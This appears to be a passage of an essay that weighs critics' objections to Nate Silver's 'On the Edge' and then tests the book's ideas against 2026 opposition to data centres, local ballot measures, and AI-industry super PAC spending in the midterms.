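Mowshowitz calls Silver's conclusion about AI "incomplete but eminently reasonable", but he finds the argument leading up to it abrupt. He excuses this because the book was already long and the subject needs a great deal of background. He found no errors in the technical explanations.

A reader learns a lot about the downsides of stopping from the long discussion of stagnation but, because of this brevity, much less about why a very capable AI might escape human control, or what researchers could do about it with more time.

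This objection weakens the book's account of AI more than any of Mowshowitz's others. It doesn't refute the conclusion, but it leaves too little support to persuade anyone who began by disagreeing.

### Life as a casino

Leif Weatherby and Ben Recht, in The Point's *The Bookmaker*, reject the idea of treating life like a casino. They read Silver as claiming that gambling can tell people what to do in any situation, and that someone who turns everything into numbers and bets the odds is righteous even if he loses it all. The last claim is unfair, because Silver's main complaint about Bankman-Fried is that he was willing to lose it all. Silver also respects instinct more than they acknowledge. He quotes the explorer Victor Vescovo on why pilots should not just trust their gut, and concludes that people can trust it once they have trained enough.

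But Silver does apply poker ideas well outside the game. He argues that the world might have done better to treat COVID-19 as a "raise-or-fold situation", in which a player should either bet more or give up the hand, but never just match the other player's bet. He says New Zealand raised, Sweden folded, and both did better than the many countries that took a middle course. Mowshowitz agrees, at least for the time before vaccines. Two countries are not much evidence, though, and New Zealand had the advantage of being a remote group of islands.

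The criticism has more force when the subject is AI. A poker player can calculate the odds, and a sports bettor can check his estimates against thousands of results, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to check a forecast against. A person's p(doom) is a hunch expressed as a number, and Silver counts comfort with quantifying intuitions among the virtues of a good risk-taker. The number makes the hunch easier to argue with but no more accurate. Still, governments and companies have to make decisions about AI, and a person who refuses to name a probability will still act as if he had one.

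Dave Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, reviewed the book for Foreign Policy in *‘On the Edge’ Puts Its Bets in the Wrong Places* (2024). *What Nate Silver gets wrong* summarizes his objection that the book celebrates the gambling economy and has no notion of systemic risk, the danger that failures will spread through a system and hurt people who never placed a bet.

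Silver does discuss the people who lose money. He estimates that in 2022 Americans lost $60 billion in licensed gambling, $40 billion in unlicensed gambling and about $30 billion in state lotteries, whose tickets the poor buy disproportionately. But these people chose to play, so their losses aren't really a reply to Karpf. The AI chapters are a better reply, since human extinction would be the most extreme harm to bystanders.

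Karpf's point is still useful for smaller disasters, because the people who make a bet and the people who pay for it may be different. Suppose, to take an example that is not Karpf's, that releasing an AI system has a 90 per cent chance of gaining the world $10 billion and a 10 per cent chance of costing it $100 billion. The world should expect to lose $1 billion:

(0.9 × $10bn) − (0.1 × $100bn) = −$1bn

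If the company keeps half the gains and can't lose more than $5 billion before it goes bankrupt, it should expect to make $4 billion:

(0.9 × $5bn) − (0.1 × $5bn) = $4bn

A company can therefore reason impeccably about expected value and release the system anyway. Extinction is different, because it would kill the founders too.

### One book or several

National Review's critic finds the comparison of the River and the Village the most interesting and cohesive part of the book, and thinks the book's thesis becomes much fuzzier after the introduction. The Daily Economy's reviewer, in *Poker is Fun, AI is Intimidating*, calls the book a "fascinating, ill-constructed mess" and enjoys the casino half as pop sociology. The Actuarial Review's critic sees two books in it, a fun one about gambling and a fuzzy one about the world Riverians are said to dominate, and doubts that the first helps anyone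 understand the second.

Silver built the book from three separate ideas, so he could hardly deny all of this. Mowshowitz was happy to read it as a collection of topics, and he defends the connection between gambling and investing. He argues that a stock option that expires the same day is closer to a sports bet than to buying the stock and holding it for a month. That connection weakens as the book goes on. A sports bettor learns the result within hours and a venture capitalist within ten years or so, and both can then adjust. If AI goes as badly as Yudkowsky expects, nobody will be left to adjust. The reviewers' complaint about structure is mostly a matter of taste until the AI chapters, where it becomes a real doubt about whether poker has much to teach about AI.

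Peter McCluskey, who blogs at Bayesian Investor, is more sympathetic and finds the book valuable for understanding analytical risk-takers. He writes that Silver divides "the interesting parts of the world" into two tribes, and his wording makes it likely that he belongs to one of them.

In the summer of 2025, the Cato Institute's reviewer recommended the book to readers who knew little about effective altruism, language models and Bankman-Fried. But he called it a product of 2021 to 2024 and warned that its topics might not be relevant in a few years. He was probably right about Bankman-Fried, but he was wrong about AI, which by November 2026 worried Silver far more than when he wrote the book.

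## Two tests of the frame: data centres and campaign money

The paperback of *On the Edge* came out in 2025 with a new preface. The publisher's description still calls it a guide to the River, and in ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, Silver called the book his best work. But in the same interview he sounded less sure about decoupling. He said he never quite knows whether to judge an argument on its own or consider who is making it, because in poker the same action can mean very different things from different players. In August 2026 he discussed a dispute in which people cared much more about who was offering a technology than about the technology itself.

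### Data centres in Wisconsin and Michigan

Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco journalist who used to work for Substack, spent about ten days in Wisconsin and Michigan asking people why they opposed data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that AI companies need. This opposition baffled her friends in the industry, who wondered if people had watched too many TikToks about water. Silver (2026) introduces their conversation, *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, by saying that about 70 per cent of Americans oppose building data centres in their own communities.

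Sun had expected people to be angry about AI taking their jobs. Most of them hardly mentioned AI unless she asked, and they usually thought ChatGPT was fine but sometimes not very useful. They were furious with their mayor or council for selling out to a rich company. She told Silver that people in the Midwest worry about a big corporation rather than the big model that worries people in San Francisco.

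Secrecy made this worse. Developers often had several towns bid for the same project, and they asked officials to sign nondisclosure agreements so that the towns could not compare offers. The agreements also kept farmers from finding out who wanted their land and raising the price. Residents heard only code names like Project Cannoli, used for a Google data centre in Van Buren, Michigan. When false rumours spread on Facebook, officials who had signed could not correct them. Many supporters of the projects told Sun they regretted the agreements, and she says Microsoft has stopped using them.

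The story that most persuaded Sun came from Saline, Michigan, which by her account has fewer than 3,000 people and a township board whose members are all part-time. The board voted 4 to 1 against a data centre for OpenAI's Stargate project. The developer sued, and the township then accepted the data centre. A company is entitled to go to court if it thinks a board has broken the law, but a board like this one can hardly afford to fight the case, even if it might win.

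The residents' other complaints vary in strength. Sun takes the concern about electricity seriously, because a large data centre strains the grid and may need a new power plant. She thinks the worry about water is overblown. Saline and Janesville, Wisconsin, both have a golf course next to the site. By her rough estimate, the course would use about as much water as the data centre, yet nobody was complaining about the course. The jobs are real but mostly temporary. Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, took up to 10,000 workers to build, while a finished data centre may need only about 50. One of Silver's readers, from northeastern Pennsylvania, commented that warehouse developers had promised people there the same jobs and tax revenue, and that they had ended up with a lot of trucks.

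People at the AI companies sometimes tell Sun that they have a public relations problem. Silver thought the problem went beyond public relations, since it is rational to doubt that a project will benefit your town when the officials who negotiated it have promised not to talk about it.

### A bet on other people's behalf

Sun had read *On the Edge* in July to understand Silicon Valley's attitude to risk. She hears people in the industry say that there may be a 20 per cent chance that AI kills everyone but a 50 per cent chance that everyone lives forever, so the expected value is good and they are willing to take the bet. She doubts that most people would. Her larger objection is that Silicon Valley takes the bet without asking everyone else who has to live with the risk. The people she met in the Midwest had a smaller version of the same complaint. They said Mark Zuckerberg could put the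 data centre in his own backyard instead of Janesville's.

The objection about consent would apply even if the developers shared all the profits and were certain to die with everyone else in a catastrophe. A surgeon may be right that an operation has a 90 per cent chance of success, but she still has to ask the patient, who can refuse for reasons she finds silly. So a developer can't answer the objection by showing that the expected value is positive.

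Silver described the industry's offer as a "90-10 gamble", with a 90 per cent chance of a utopia where nobody has to work and a 10 per cent chance of destroying all value in the universe. He said he didn't want the utopia, though he likes being able to give ChatGPT an error log at two in the morning and get to bed sooner. His objection is awkward for the developers because he understands odds as well as anyone, so they can't easily dismiss it as a misunderstanding of the risk.

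There are two decent replies. The weaker one is that the world would have neither electricity nor the internet if inventors had needed everyone's consent. But the inventors of the internet did not think it had a one in ten chance of killing everybody. The stronger reply is that stopping AI also imposes a choice on people who never agreed to it, such as a dying patient who would gladly accept the risk for a chance of a cure. Neither side can therefore meet a standard of unanimous consent. Democracies usually settle such conflicts by voting, but in the Saline case the board's vote did not settle the matter.

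### Village, Wilderness or neither

The opponents Sun met have more in common with Mowshowitz's Wilderness, where he places most Trump supporters, than with the Village. Most of them don't work at universities or newspapers, and the officials who made the deals were among the people they were angriest with. Silver noticed a resemblance too. He said that people's anxieties can be reasonable even when they express them irrationally, and gave as an example the belief among Trump's supporters that elites have rigged the game.

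But the Wilderness doesn't fit very well either. Sun puts opinion at about 70 to 30 against data centres, with Democrats only slightly more opposed than Republicans, and most of the politicians who took up the cause were Democrats. The building trades, whose unions tend to support Democrats, are very keen on data centres. Abdul El-Sayed, a progressive running for the Senate in Michigan, opposed them, but he was also the only person Sun met on her trip who was an enthusiastic user of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He worried about AI threatening humanity's existence, which she thinks of as a San Francisco concern. Most opponents probably belong to none of these groups, as Silver's account would predict, since he puts the great majority of Americans outside both elites.

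Sun expects opposition to AI to become mostly a left-wing cause. Progressives already have many reasons to dislike it, including its effects on labour, civil rights and the environment. Some social conservatives dislike it too, but she thinks business has enough influence in the Republican Party to keep most of its politicians neutral or friendly.

In a January 2025 essay called "It's time to come to grips with AI", Silver criticised left-wing commentators who dismissed chatbots as useless "stochastic parrots", which merely repeat patterns in text. He later told Sun he had argued that the tools were already doing interesting things, and that AI gave the left a chance to make all its points about oligarchy and corporate power. The residents she met were making those points, and didn't need an opinion on whether chatbots work to do so.

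Silver agreed with her that scepticism about AI suits the left better, but he thought opinion was still forming. In Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, Francesca Hong, who supported a moratorium on data centres, led the polls by 22 points but lost by one. Those polls could at least be checked against the result. Polls about issues can't be, and people who have barely thought about a subject often give whatever answer sounds smart. He judged that feeling about AI was negative but fairly weak. Sun's reporting partly supports this, because data centres were a top issue for people who lived near one but a minor issue for nearly everyone else.

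Three months later, voters provided a better check. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that on 3 November voters backed restrictions or bans in all but one of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, voters in Defiance and Conneaut banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and voters in Piqua and Upper Sandusky banned them altogether. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry, so 40 out of 41 overstates national opposition. But a Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71 per cent of Ohioans wanted a temporary ban on new construction. Trump has carried Ohio three times, so a majority that large must include many of his voters.

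Sun's forecast did better among politicians. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Democratic senator Ed Markey predicting that technology executives would have to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas.

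In Texas, Democrats won the races for senator, governor and agriculture commissioner. The new senator, James Talarico, wants to end a sales-tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state $3.3 billion. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes an organiser in El Paso who said rural counties understood the issue especially well because the people closing their schools for lack of money were also giving billions to data centres. A conservative farmer could make this argument as easily as a socialist. Greg Abbott, the outgoing Republican governor, had already moved to slow some construction. Politicians seem to be dividing by party on data centres much faster than voters are.

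### Leading the Future against Public First

In his early 2026 essay "The singularity won't be gentle", Silver argued that Silicon Valley is bad at politics. He had also told ChinaTalk that politics is not a very effective use of money, except perhaps at the local level. The AI industry then spent tens of millions of dollars on the midterms.

Most of the money came from two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The networks look like the two halves of the River that disagree about AI. Silver did not make this comparison, and his book came out a year before the first network existed.

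Leading the Future, a political network started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

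Public First started a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave $20 million to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems to, since the gift could let the nonprofit spend more of its other money on elections.

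PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026) adds up the federal filings through 11 November.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending for and against candidates | $36.0 million | $26.8 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against | $15.0 million for |
| Bores's share of the total | 23% | 56% |

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which NOTUS calls one of the first state AI safety laws. Congress had twice failed to limit such laws because members of both parties objected, so Leading the Future had a good reason to make an example of him. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, had used the same strategy in 2024. It built up an enormous fund, attacked a few candidates who wanted regulation and gave generously to friendly ones in both parties. If the threat is credible, other politicians will avoid the subject, and the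 group won't have to spend the money.

Bores came second in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Public First had outspent its rival, Leading the Future, on the race by nearly two to one. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so other politicians had little reason to conclude that doing so was politically dangerous.

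After that, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. An analyst at the watchdog group Public Citizen told him the companies had underestimated how much the public despised the data-centre buildout.

Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general-election race supports his view. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. About $2.3 million came from its Republican arm. The rest apparently came from Building the Future, which Citation Needed describes as the network's pro-data-centre arm. Building the Future started advertising in mid-October and spent $2.5 million in all. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

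How well the money did depends on which races one counts. By PaidForPolitics' count, 69 per cent of what Leading the Future's side spent on races with a declared winner backed that winner. But much of it went to safe seats, where the candidate would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) looks at crypto and AI committees together and finds that most of their money in competitive races went to losers. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But it was a bad year for Republicans, and most of those whom either network supported in the closest races lost. A good poker player would not judge the decision to back them by the result alone, and one can't tell from the result whether AI money hurt them.

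Among the donors, this was a fight within the River. Venture capitalists and the president of OpenAI paid for one side, and the head of a rival AI company helped to pay for the other. They all expect AI to be enormously important but disagree about how much the government should restrain it. The sides don't divide neatly into accelerationists and safety advocates, because Anthropic is also racing to build the technology, and its rivals can fairly suspect it of favouring rules that it would find easier to follow than they would. Whatever the donors spent, voters decided the contest, and many of them disliked the whole industry.

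### The statement on Anthropic

A statement of 18 November called Anthropic unsafe, and its signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists.

A safety researcher might sign the statement because he wants Anthropic to slow down, and an accelerationist because he resents its support for regulation, so the statement is poor evidence that the two camps have come to agree about AI. It does show that a Riverian's view of how fast to build AI doesn't reliably predict which company he will oppose. In June, Amodei's money supported the candidate who wanted stricter rules, and five months later safety researchers signed the statement against his company.
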